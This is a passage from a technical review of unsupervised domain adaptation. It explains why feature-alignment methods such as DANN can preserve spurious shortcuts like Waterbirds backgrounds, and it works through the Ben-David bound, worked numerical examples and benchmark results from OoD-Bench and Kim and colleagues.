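Kouw and Loog do not discuss spurious correlations by name, and their January 2019 review predates Waterbirds, but several passages are relevant to the problem. Most directly, they warn that matching the source and target input distributions does not ensure that labels depend on inputs in the same way in both domains. They repeat this warning as a limitation of DANN and add that high-dimensional data usually allow many transformations that align the inputs but not the classes.

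They also describe a condition under which alignment is safe. The transformation t must satisfy p(t(x) | y) = q(t(x) | y), meaning that each class has the same distribution of transformed features in both domains. In Waterbirds, a transformation would meet this condition if it kept the bird and discarded the background, but not if it kept the background. The condition is close to the idea of a signal feature. Checking it directly requires target labels, and the theorem they cite needs further assumptions to avoid using them.

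One inference-based approach even permits a change in p(y | x), despite the review's exclusion of concept shift. It assumes a λ-shift, which limits how far each class probability may move:

(1 − λ) p(y | x) ≤ q(y | x) ≤ p(y | x) + λ (1 − p(y | x))

With λ = 0 the probabilities are the same in both domains, and with λ = 1 they can differ arbitrarily. Suppose a classifier sees only the background, and 95% of source photographs with water show a waterbird. Setting λ = 0.5 allows the target share to be anywhere between 47.5% and 97.5%, which includes the 50% in the invented example. A method of this kind can therefore prepare for a broken correlation. But someone has to choose λ, and they cannot tell from unlabelled images how much the label probabilities have changed.

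Surveys also cover negative transfer, where adaptation makes a classifier worse than no adaptation. Kouw and Loog describe an estimator that compares each candidate with the source-only classifier under the least favourable target labels, and keeps the source-only classifier if no candidate is sure to do better. They note that it can perform poorly when the source classifier is a bad choice for the target. This is the situation after a shortcut breaks, when a guarantee of doing no worse than a background rule with 50% accuracy is of very little use.

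The passage on causality comes closest to a remedy. A researcher who knows which variables differ between the domains and how they affect the features can assume a stable relation to the label for only some features, and can sometimes identify which features stay reliable. Kouw and Loog reported in 2019 that procedures for inferring such causal structure did not scale beyond dozens of variables. An image has many thousands of pixels, so a person would first have had to supply the relevant features (bird, background).

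### Wilson and Cook: new inputs, same task

Wilson and Cook distinguish between domains and tasks, following an earlier survey of transfer learning. A domain consists of a feature space and the distribution of the inputs, while a task consists of a set of labels and the function that predicts them. In domain adaptation, the domain changes and the task stays the same. One of their examples of transfer is a model trained on handwritten digits and then used to recognize house numbers.

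This definition is an awkward fit for the shifts considered here. Wilson and Cook count a large change in class frequencies as a change of task, for instance when a source has 100 examples of one class and 10,000 of another and the target has the reverse. On a strict reading, the change in the share of tumour patches in Camelyon17 may therefore not be domain adaptation. Waterbirds on new backgrounds do qualify, since the function from photograph to bird has not changed. The definition thus puts a shift that breaks a shortcut in the same category as the house numbers, where mainly the look of the digits changes.

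Wilson and Cook classify methods by how they work. The largest group, which includes DANN, DAN and CORAL, learns domain-invariant features. Other methods translate images from one domain into the style of the other, keep separate normalisation statistics for each domain, or combine several models. Others move the decision boundary into regions with few target examples, and self-training lowers prediction entropy for the same purpose. Wilson and Cook note that many methods combine these ideas.

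A method's mechanism does not by itself determine which shifts the method can handle. For example, translating a photograph of a waterbird into a drawing keeps the water in the background. If 95% of the waterbirds in the source images are on water, the same will be true of the translated images, and a classifier trained on them can still learn to classify birds by their background.

More recent reviews still rely on broad technical categories. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) divides the field into traditional and deep-learning methods, runs the most common algorithms on public datasets of natural and medical images, and advises on networks, training approaches and adaptation methods for different types of data. This advice is useful, but the type of data does not determine the type of shift. For example, a model trained on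 scans from two hospitals with different disease rates can use the look of each hospital's scans as a shortcut for predicting disease, whereas a model trained on scans from only one hospital cannot.

### Surveys of spurious correlations

*The Clever Hans Mirage* groups methods by the stage of training at which they intervene. Data-centric methods change the training set, for example by generating new examples or rebalancing groups. Representation-learning methods, such as Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation, change what the network learns. Post-hoc methods correct a trained model or use a second training stage. The post-hoc category also includes Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of minimising the loss of the worst-performing group. The remaining methods are in a small "specialised" category.

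*The Clever Hans Mirage* barely covers unlabelled target data. It discusses domain generalisation, group robustness, shortcut learning and simplicity bias (the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first) as related fields, but not domain adaptation. Its only passage on adapting to a new distribution is half a sentence on Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation. None of its six proposed directions for future research involves learning from unlabelled target inputs.

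A reader could even come across a relevant method without recognising it. The survey's section on ensembles names DivDis, which trains an ensemble to disagree on target inputs, but describes it only as a two-stage ensemble strategy. It doesn't mention that DivDis uses target data, which is what would interest a reader with a UDA problem.

The formal definition of a spurious correlation in *The Clever Hans Mirage* is also narrower than the problem. It requires a one-to-many mapping, where the same attribute appears with more than one label in the training set, so water would have to appear behind some landbirds as well as waterbirds. Taken literally, the definition covers incomplete correlations but excludes complete ones.

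The dataset table, by contrast, is too broad. It lists Office-Home and PACS alongside Waterbirds and CelebA, with no column showing whether a dataset changes the style of the images or breaks a correlation. Going by the measurements in *OoD-Bench*, someone who picked Office-Home to test robustness to shortcuts would mostly be testing robustness to changes in style.

The survey is more useful on measurement. Besides worst-group accuracy, it defines average-group accuracy, which weights every group equally, and bias-conflicting accuracy, which averages over the groups where the shortcut points to the wrong label. In Waterbirds, these groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. All three metrics require test examples labeled with both the class and the shortcut, which UDA does not provide for the target domain.

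Terminology may be one reason the two bodies of work have so little contact. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists four names for what it treats as one problem (the three in its title and "Clever Hans behaviour") and describes separate lines of research under each. Kouw and Loog's setting also has several names, including "transductive transfer learning" and "robustness to data shifts", so they could not rule out having missed papers. A search for "spurious correlation" would miss their warning about alignment.

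### Choosing a method from these surveys

A hospital might have labelled chest X-rays from its own patients and unlabelled ones from a second hospital. In the labelled images, a metal token often appears on scans of patients with pneumonia. The hospital's engineers would learn from Kouw and Loog to ask what each method assumes, not to treat alignment as a guarantee, and to prefer a method whose workings they can inspect, but not how to check whether the link between token and disease holds at the second hospital. The label-shift test could also mislead them.

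*The Clever Hans Mirage* would help them suspect the token in the first place. Its healthcare chapter covers networks that infer the hospital from an X-ray and adjust their predictions accordingly, and surgical markings that act as cues in skin photographs. It recommends holding out entire hospitals for validation, and cites a finding by DeGrave and colleagues that a model can exploit a shortcut and still look accurate on an external test set. This could happen if the second hospital used its tokens in the same way. But holding out hospitals requires labelled scans from several of them, and the survey gives no advice on using the unlabelled scans.

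Neither source shows how adaptation methods rank under the two kinds of shift. Kouw and Loog give no benchmark results, and the table in *The Clever Hans Mirage* describes datasets without reporting how any method performs on them. The review *Robustness to Spurious Correlation* calls for more work on language data and core learning algorithms, and for a new dataset in which researchers can control both the types and the levels of spurious features. Researchers can already vary the level of one type of spurious feature, because Waterbirds exists in versions with different strengths of correlation.

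The choice of measure can also hide the problem. In segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, the usual scores measure how well the predicted region overlaps the true one. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, cite recent segmentation surveys for work on domain and style shift, and observe that most tests for spurious correlations were designed for classification. They turned Waterbirds into a segmentation task and trained one model on a balanced set and another on a set in which 95% of birds appeared on their usual background. They then tested both models on a balanced set.

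With a standard network and loss, the share of bird pixels that the model assigned to the wrong type of bird rose from 5.7% to 12.6%, while the share it labeled as background rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%. The model still detected most of the bird pixels but more often misclassified the type of bird. Group DRO barely helped, with 11.7% of bird pixels assigned to the wrong type. Achara and colleagues note that a per-class overlap score registers these errors but does not distinguish them from badly drawn outlines. An engineer who saw only the lower score might look for a method that handles style better, when the problem was the model's reliance on the background.

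## Why can matching source and target features preserve a shortcut?

Alignment methods compare how often each feature value occurs in the source and in the target. A shortcut breaks when its relation to the label changes, which can happen while its frequency stays the same. For example, if half the images in each domain show water, a network that represents each image only by whether its background is water matches the two domains perfectly, regardless of which birds appear on each background.

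The theorem behind DANN accounts for this failure with the term β, which DANN's loss does not control. β grows when the features stop predicting the same labels in both domains.

### The Ben-David bound, term by term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove the bound that Ganin and colleagues used to justify DANN. It covers two-class problems and holds for every classifier h in a fixed set H. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

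target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + β

- The source error is the error rate on the labelled distribution, which training can reduce directly.
- The divergence d compares disagreement rates. Take two classifiers from H and measure how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. Then d is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs in H. It requires no labels.
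- The best joint error β is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. Computing it requires target labels.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves β. If h misclassifies a target image, then either h* misclassifies it too or the two disagree on it. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That disagreement rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½ d. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

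β is constant for a fixed H, but an alignment method also learns the features, which restricts H to the classifiers those features allow. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) point out that this smaller set contains fewer pairs that could disagree, so d can only fall or stay the same. It also contains fewer candidates for the best joint classifier, so β can only rise or stay the same. The training loss reflects any fall in d but not any rise in β.

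### A worked example

Suppose the two classes are equally common in both domains and each image has two binary features, a signal and a shortcut, which are independent given the label. The signal agrees with the label 90% of the time in both domains. The shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time in the source and 50% of the time in the target.

Each feature takes either value half the time in both domains, so a network that keeps only one of them has an alignment penalty of zero. Keeping both can make the penalty positive, because the features usually agree in the source, where both usually agree with the label, but agree only half the time in the target. The four combinations have probabilities of 43%, 7%, 7% and 43% in the source and 25% each in the target. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.36. If H contains every possible rule on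 the features, ½ d equals this distance.

| Features kept | Source error | ½ d | β | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 10% | 0 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Shortcut only | 5% | 0 | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 5% | 36% | 20% | 61% | 50% |

The last column is for the rule with the lowest source error. When the network keeps both features, that rule still follows the shortcut wherever the two conflict, so keeping the signal doesn't improve the rule's accuracy.

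The full bound is lowest for the signal, at 30%. But an alignment method minimises only the source error and the divergence, which add up to 5% for the shortcut and 10% for the signal, so it selects the shortcut. Raising the weight λ on the alignment penalty cannot change this, because the penalty is zero for both.

Networks usually train on cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label). In the example, a strong enough alignment penalty raises this loss on the target. The source loss is 0.12 with both features and 0.20 with the shortcut alone. If the penalty is λ times the total variation distance, keeping the signal lowers the source loss by 0.08 but adds 0.36λ to the penalty. When λ is above about 0.22, the best solution therefore discards the signal, and the target loss rises from 0.79 to 1.52. Guessing 50/50 on every image would give 0.69.

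Methods that take classes into account have the same problem. CDAN's discriminator receives the features multiplied by the predicted class probabilities. The classifier computes those probabilities from the features, so the products match whenever the features do. In MCD, the source labels train both classifiers to give the same 95% and 5% predictions for each value of the shortcut, so they also agree on the target. *Interventional Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports a similar problem in experiments with coloured images, where DANN's accuracy drops as the correlation between colour and label in the source gets stronger.

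The example depends on the signal being noisier than the shortcut. If the signal always agreed with the label, using it would give zero source error and a lower objective value than using the shortcut. A network might still learn the shortcut because it is easier to learn.

### Perfect alignment with every label reversed

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment creates a misleading feature. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have label 1. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" labels every input in both domains correctly, so β is zero.

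Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains then cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and no discriminator can tell them apart. But the upper half has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. Whatever a classifier predicts for a given feature value, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so

source error + target error = 1

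for every classifier on these features. β has gone from 0 to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target input wrong.

This feature extractor is rather contrived because it treats the two domains differently. Johansson and colleagues give an example that doesn't require this. Their inputs are points in a square centred on the origin, and a point has label 1 if it lies in the upper half. Source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points fill the other two.

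| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | Upper left | Upper right |
| Label 0 | Lower right | Lower left |

A network that keeps only the vertical coordinate can classify both domains perfectly. A network that keeps only the horizontal coordinate can also classify the source perfectly, with the rule "label 1 on the left", but this rule misclassifies every target point. Both networks can reach zero source error, and both have zero alignment penalty because each coordinate has the same distribution in both domains. Nothing in the data therefore favours the vertical coordinate.

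This is a complete correlation, since no source point separates left from upper. It is also a covariate shift, and a perfectly aligned representation that works in both domains exists. Johansson and colleagues conclude that even together, these assumptions don't make adaptation possible, with alignment or any other method. The worked example is worse in one respect, because there the wrong feature gives a lower source error than the right one.

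### How much error the mismatch causes

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces β with a more direct measure, the gap |f_S − f_T|, where f_S and f_T are the probabilities of label 1 given the features in the source and target. The bound on target error is the sum of the source error, a divergence between the feature distributions, and this gap, averaged over whichever domain makes it smaller. In the worked example, the probability of label 1 given the shortcut is 95% or 5% in the source and 50% in the target, a gap of 45 points. The bound is therefore 5% + 0 + 45% = 50%, equal to the target error.

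A large upper bound doesn't prove that a method will fail. For this reason, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, derive a lower bound:

target error ≥ average gap |f_S − f_T| − source error − distance between source and target features

Here the average gap is taken over whichever domain makes it larger. For the shortcut, the gap is 45%, the source error is 5% and the feature distance is zero, so a network that keeps only the shortcut has a target error of at least 45% − 5% − 0 = 40% with any classifier on top. If a method reduces both the source error and the feature distance to zero, the target error equals the gap.

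Mehra and colleagues illustrate this with clusters of points in a plane and a network that projects them onto a line. They compute the best projection for the alignment objective in three cases. In the first, the source and target labels agree and adaptation succeeds. In the second, the points are the same but the target labels are reversed. Because the method never uses target labels, it chooses the same projection, and its target error is 100%. In the third, two projections satisfy the objective equally well, but one has a low target error and the other a high one.

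Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, replace the inequalities with an exact equation. It applies to cross-entropy, for the classifier that is optimal on the source given the features:

target loss = source loss + conditional label divergence + representation covariate shift

The conditional label divergence is the extra loss that arises because the same features go with different label probabilities in the target. The covariate shift is the extra loss that arises because the target contains more examples, or fewer, with features that are hard to classify even in the source. The equation gives these figures for the worked example:

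| Features kept | Source loss | Conditional label divergence | Covariate shift | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Shortcut only | 0.20 | 1.32 | 0 | 1.52 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

Using the shortcut alone instead of both features removes the covariate shift of 0.21 but raises the conditional label divergence by 0.86. Wu and colleagues describe DANN as regularising the covariate shift but not the conditional label divergence. They add that aligning the conditional label distributions is impossible in principle with one source and no target labels.

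### Why alignment works on MNIST-M

The same analysis explains DANN's success in adapting from MNIST to MNIST-M, where only the background changes. Wu and colleagues argue that digit shape is the only thing present in both domains that predicts the label. A network that has to classify source images and match source and target features therefore has to use shape, and the label probabilities then match as well.

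They also change the target in the quadrant example so that all its points lie on the vertical axis. The horizontal coordinate is now zero for every target point but varies in the source, so a network that keeps it incurs an alignment penalty. Keeping the vertical coordinate incurs no penalty, so DANN should learn the right rule.

Alignment can thus remove a shortcut if the shortcut's distribution changes, which depends partly on how the target dataset was built. In Waterbirds, 26% of the training photographs and 50% of the test photographs have a water background, while the share of waterbirds barely changes. With the training set as source and the test set as target, the total variation distance between source and target would be 0.24 for a representation of the background alone and 0.01 for one of the bird alone. The alignment objective therefore somewhat favors discarding the background.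 It would no longer do so if the test set had the same share of water backgrounds as the training set, even if backgrounds in the test set were still independent of the birds.

Colored MNIST is much closer to the worked example. About half the digits are red in both the training sets and the test set, so a rule based on colour alone has almost no penalty. Its source error, averaged over the two training sets, is 15%, compared with 25% for a rule based on shape. The alignment objective therefore favours colour, even though colour fails on the test set, at least if the network can't do better by combining the two features at a low penalty.

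### When class frequencies differ

Alignment can also fail without a shortcut, as the tumour frequencies in Camelyon17 showed. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives a similar example in which 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive. If alignment is perfect and the classifier makes no source errors, it misclassifies at least 40% of the target. (The thesis gives an accuracy of at most 20%, but the stated frequencies allow up to 60%.) Source-only training would have worked well in this example.

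Zhao and colleagues prove a general version. Let d_JS be the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and at most 1. If the class frequencies are further apart than the feature distributions, then

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_JS between class frequencies − d_JS between features)²

Better alignment reduces the second distance, which raises the minimum error. Using a separate feature extractor for each domain doesn't help. However, the bound is loose. With perfect alignment and Arjovsky's frequencies, it guarantees a combined error of at least about 7%, whereas simple counting gives 40%.

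Zhao and colleagues then trained DANN on four transfers among MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose class frequencies differ. Target accuracy rose in fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the theory, but the curves alone don't show that the difference in class frequencies caused it. A growing mismatch of the kind in the interval example could have the same effect.

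This lower bound does not explain why alignment preserves shortcuts. In the interval example, the classes are balanced, so the bound is zero although the errors sum to one. The same is true of the worked example. Label shift and a broken shortcut are separate reasons for alignment to fail, and fixing one may not help with the other.

### Matching each class separately

Comparing source and target features within each class would solve this problem in the worked example. Among images with label 1, the shortcut has the value 1 in 95% of source images and 50% of target images, so the comparison would penalise the shortcut heavily and the signal not at all.

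The comparison requires target labels. If a method uses its own predictions instead, and those predictions follow the shortcut, then every target image with predicted label 1 has shortcut value 1. The same is true of source images with predicted label 1, so the classes appear to match and the comparison fails to detect the difference it should.

Arjovsky shows that class-conditional alignment can fail even when true labels are available, as when a method aligns several labelled domains. The failure can occur when labels are noisy and the input distribution changes. Suppose that 90% of round objects and 10% of pointed ones are positive in both domains, but the share of round objects rises from 50% in one domain to 80% in the other. Roundness is a signal feature in the sense used here, and the rule "positive if round" has an error of 10% in both domains. Yet the share of round objects rises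 from 90% to 97% among positives and from 10% to 31% among negatives. Strict class-conditional alignment would therefore discard roundness. Arjovsky proves that under this kind of label noise, it discards every useful representation for all but exceptional pairs of input distributions.

This objection is weaker when labels are clean. If every round object were positive and every pointed one negative, roundness would match perfectly between source and target within each class, no matter how common round objects were.

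### Does correcting for label shift help?

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, aim to match features within classes without target labels. They assume generalised label shift, meaning that some representation has the same distribution within each class in both domains, although the class frequencies may differ. Their method estimates the class weights q(y)/p(y) much as Black Box Shift Estimation does, reweights the source examples accordingly, and aligns their features with the target's.

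They add this correction to DANN, CDAN and a third method, and report that the corrected versions outperform the originals, by very large margins where class frequencies differ a lot. This correction is the right remedy for the failure in Arjovsky's first example.

In the worked example, a classifier that follows the shortcut predicts each class half the time in both domains, so the estimated weights are all 1 and the corrected method is identical to the original.

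When the shortcut's frequency also changes, the correction can make matters worse. In the invented bird example with the skewed source, the share of water backgrounds falls from 50% to 20% while the share of waterbirds stays at 50%. Plain alignment would penalise the background, with a total variation distance of 0.30, but not the bird. If the classifier currently relies on the background, however, its predictions lead to an estimate that only 17% of target birds are waterbirds, as calculated earlier for the label-shift test.

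| Feature kept | Distance without correction | Distance after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.30 | 0 |
| Bird | 0 | 0.33 |

After reweighting, the source has 20% water backgrounds, like the target, but only 17% waterbirds, compared with 50% in the target. Reweighting has therefore removed the penalty for using the background shortcut and added one for using the bird. If the classifier had relied on the bird from the start, the weights would have stayed at 1, and the penalty would have correctly fallen on the background. The estimated weights tend to reinforce whichever feature the classifier already uses.

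Tachet des Combes and colleagues state that reweighted alignment is sound if the feature space can be divided into one region per class, with every example falling in its class's region in both domains. A broken shortcut violates this condition because half of each class falls in the wrong region in the target domain.

### Other conditions under which alignment is sound

Methods other than alignment lack this guarantee too. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove that covariate shift combined with either a small divergence or a low best joint error, but not both, is not enough for any algorithm without target labels. In one of their examples, source points labelled 0 alternate along a line with target points labelled 1. Covariate shift holds because no input has conflicting labels. With enough points, threshold rules can barely distinguish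 the two distributions, but the best joint error of any such rule is close to 1.

In the worked example, the divergence and the joint error are both small only if the learner keeps the signal alone. Keeping both features leaves a divergence of 0.36, and keeping the shortcut alone leaves a joint error of 55%. Assuming that both quantities are small would be enough to pick the signal, but the learner cannot verify the joint error without target labels.

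Instead of equal distributions, Johansson and colleagues propose requiring only that the source contain enough examples of everything that occurs in the target. A penalty based on this idea is zero for target features that are common enough in the source, even if their frequencies differ. In the worked example, every combination of signal and shortcut makes up at least 7% of the source, so with a threshold below that the network could keep both features without being penalized. This removes the pressure to discard the signal, but the rule with the lowest source error still follows the shortcut. Weighting source images to match the target's feature frequencies wouldn't change that rule either. Among source images where the features conflict, 68% have the label that the shortcut indicates, and giving all the conflicting images the same larger weight leaves that percentage unchanged.

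Having several labelled sources is more promising. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) defines a class of shifts in which spurious associations change and derives conditions under which different invariant methods succeed or fail. For UDA in particular, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, first look for features whose distribution within each class is the same across the sources. If the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time in one source and 70% in another, it fails this test and the signal passes.

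Their method JointDIP then aligns new features and the ones already found jointly between source and target. In the worked example, the shortcut has no penalty on its own, but the pair of signal and shortcut has a distance of 0.36, so adding the shortcut once the signal is in place incurs a penalty. For certain structural models, they prove that joint alignment reduces the risk of learning "label-flipping" features, whose correlation with the label has opposite signs in the source and the target. A shortcut that falls to 50% has no correlation with the label in the target, so it isn't label-flipping, but the joint penalty still applies to it.

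The first test can rule out the shortcut only if how often the shortcut agrees with the label varies across sources. If the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time in every source, it passes the test along with the signal, and more data from the same sources will not distinguish the two. Wu, Chen and colleagues estimate that, in the linear model they analyse, the number of sources must grow at least in proportion to the number of dimensions in which the features can shift.

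## How do the same methods fare under both kinds of shift?

Few studies test the same methods on both a change of style and a broken correlation. In those that do, alignment methods usually improve accuracy when the style changes, but improve it less or reduce it when a correlation breaks. The largest losses come from an experiment in which each target contains only one class, and alignment would fail on such a target even without a shortcut. On targets that contain every class, DANN's accuracy falls as the shortcut gets stronger, but DANN can still do much better than source-only training when the look of the images also changes.

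### Measuring diversity shift and correlation shift

In *OoD-Bench*, Ye and colleagues define both shifts for features z that do not determine the label. Let S be the set of feature values that occur in only one of the two domains, and T the set of values that occur in both. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫_S | p(z) − q(z) | dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √( p(z) q(z) ) Σ_y | p(y | z) − q(y | z) | dz

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either domain.

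The second formula can be applied to the invented bird example. With the skewed source, water backgrounds make up 50% of the source and 20% of the target, so their weight is √(0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.32. The weight for land is √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63. For either background, the probability of each bird type changes by 0.45, for a total of 0.9 over the two types. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43. With the balanced source, it is zero because the background doesn't predict the bird in either domain. The diversity shift is zero with either source because both domains contain both backgrounds.

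To estimate these quantities on real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict an example's domain from its image and label. Because the network receives the label, it can detect a change in p(y | z) that DANN's discriminator would miss. The researchers then estimate how the network's features are distributed in each domain, separate the shared values from the unshared ones, and approximate the integrals by sampling. But the estimate requires labels from both domains, which are not available in UDA.

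Ye and colleagues also checked whether general-purpose distances between distributions respond to a correlation shift. They varied how strongly colour goes with digit class in the Colored MNIST test set and kept this strength at 0.1 in the training set. In a final test set they introduced blue, which never occurs in training. Earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

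| Colour–class strength in test set | EMD | MMD | Correlation shift | Diversity shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 (same as training) | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1, with blue added | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

MMD rose from 0.00 to 0.01 when the correlation reversed, and to 1.00 when the new colour appeared. Long and colleagues' DAN minimises the same kind of distance, so a method of this type would strongly penalise features that encode the new colour but barely penalise features that rely on the reversed correlation.

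### Sixteen algorithms on seven datasets

Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with fifteen other algorithms. Diversity shift dominates in four of their datasets: PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from different camera locations) and Camelyon17. Correlation shift dominates in the other three: Colored MNIST, a modified CelebA, and NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles). The table shows test accuracy in per cent for ERM, the three alignment methods and four others.

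| Algorithm | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| DANN | 81.1 | 62.9 | 39.5 | 94.9 | 24.5 | 86.0 | 69.4 |
| CORAL | 81.6 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.2 | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 |
| MMD | 81.7 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.9 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| RSC | 82.8 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 94.9 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 |
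| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| VREx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| Group DRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 95.2 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |

An algorithm gains one point for each dataset where its accuracy is above ERM's margin of error and loses one for each dataset where it is below. No algorithm had a positive score on both kinds of dataset. RSC and MMD both scored +2 under diversity shift and −1 under correlation shift. VREx, which penalises differences in loss between the training domains, and Group DRO both scored −1 under diversity shift and +1 under correlation shift.

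DANN ranked last under correlation shift, scoring −3, but it also scored −2 under diversity shift. It lost 3.1 points on Terra Incognita, more than it lost on either CelebA or NICO. Its low rank is therefore weak evidence that correlation shift in particular is the problem.

Alignment with MMD reached 50.7% accuracy on Colored MNIST, which is higher than ERM's 29.9% but about what guessing would achieve, because the two classes are roughly equally common. Ye and colleagues used test labels to choose the settings, yet even IRM, the best algorithm on this dataset, stayed well below the 75% that a rule based on shape would achieve. On CelebA and NICO, no algorithm beat ERM by a large margin.

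These experiments test domain generalisation, so they are only indirect evidence about UDA. DANN, CORAL and MMD aligned several labelled training domains with one another without access to the test domain. Access to the target can make a large difference. In *Interventional Domain Adaptation*, DANN raised average accuracy on the targets it adapted to from 87.2% to 92.3% over four transfers between photo collections, but accuracy on domains it had not adapted to fell from 81.8% to 80.0%.

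### The same adaptation methods on digits and on minority groups

Kim and colleagues directly compared UDA methods by running much the same set on ordinary digit transfers and on three datasets with a shortcut. Besides methods already described, they tested ATDOC, which refines pseudo-labels for the target, and STAR, which replaces MCD's two classifiers with a distribution of classifiers. MK-MMD is the multi-kernel penalty from DAN.

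The digit tasks use either 100 or 10 unlabelled target images per class. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In its last four rows, the method named in brackets supplied the initial classifiers for Kim and colleagues' approach.

| Method | SVHN→MNIST, 100 | SVHN→MNIST, 10 | MNIST→USPS, 100 | MNIST→USPS, 10 | USPS→MNIST, 100 | USPS→MNIST, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 59.6 | 59.6 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
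| DANN | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.0 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 51.1 |
| CDAN | 63.4 | 56.9 | 80.8 | 62.0 | 58.3 | 54.8 |
| MK-MMD | 50.0 | 48.3 | 63.3 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 32.1 |
| CORAL | 75.4 | 63.6 | 90.4 | 85.4 | 75.9 | 64.7 |
| MCD | 79.1 | 61.3 | 89.3 | 84.5 | 96.1 | 85.9 |
| ATDOC | 83.3 | 59.1 | 91.1 | 73.6 | 92.6 | 87.0 |
| STAR | 76.4 | 66.8 | 90.3 | 81.3 | 94.5 | 85.2 |
| Kim et al. (ERM) | 92.0 | 87.0 | 92.1 | 87.1 | 90.3 | 86.4 |
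| Kim et al. (CDAN) | 92.5 | 87.0 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| Kim et al. (STAR) | 94.4 | 91.3 | 95.6 | 91.2 | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| Kim et al. (STAR), tuned without target labels | 92.9 | 85.1 | 93.6 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 87.6 |

The seven existing methods beat source-only training in 17 of 21 comparisons with 100 images per class, but in only 13 with 10 per class. DANN's accuracy on the transfer from USPS to MNIST dropped from 74.8% to 51.1%, below that of source-only training. Adaptation can thus be harmful when there are few target images, even if only the look of the digits changes.

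For the shortcut datasets, Kim and colleagues combined three of each dataset's four groups into the source and used the fourth as the target. The next table gives target accuracy in per cent. Group DRO and PDE also use group labels for the source. PDE trains on easy examples before adding harder ones.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
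| DANN | 35.8 | 23.5 | 0.9 |
| CDAN | 46.2 | 24.6 | 1.2 |
| MK-MMD | 45.1 | 27.7 | 2.8 |
| CORAL | 50.9 | 31.7 | 1.7 |
| MCD | 59.0 | 30.7 | 1.9 |
| ATDOC | 47.3 | 31.8 | 3.1 |
| STAR | 49.8 | 24.4 | 2.2 |
| DRST | 37.1 | 29.5 | 1.0 |
| ICON | 54.2 | 31.1 | 4.4 |
| Group DRO | 61.4 | 63.0 | 3.4 |
| PDE | 57.1 | 55.0 | 1.3 |
| Kim et al. (ERM) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| Kim et al. (ERM), tuned without target labels | 83.3 | 76.0 | 4.9 |
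| Group DRO with target labels | 90.6 | 89.3 | 73.1 |

(The paper's list of baselines has DRUDA, a distributionally robust adaptation method, where its results have DRST.)

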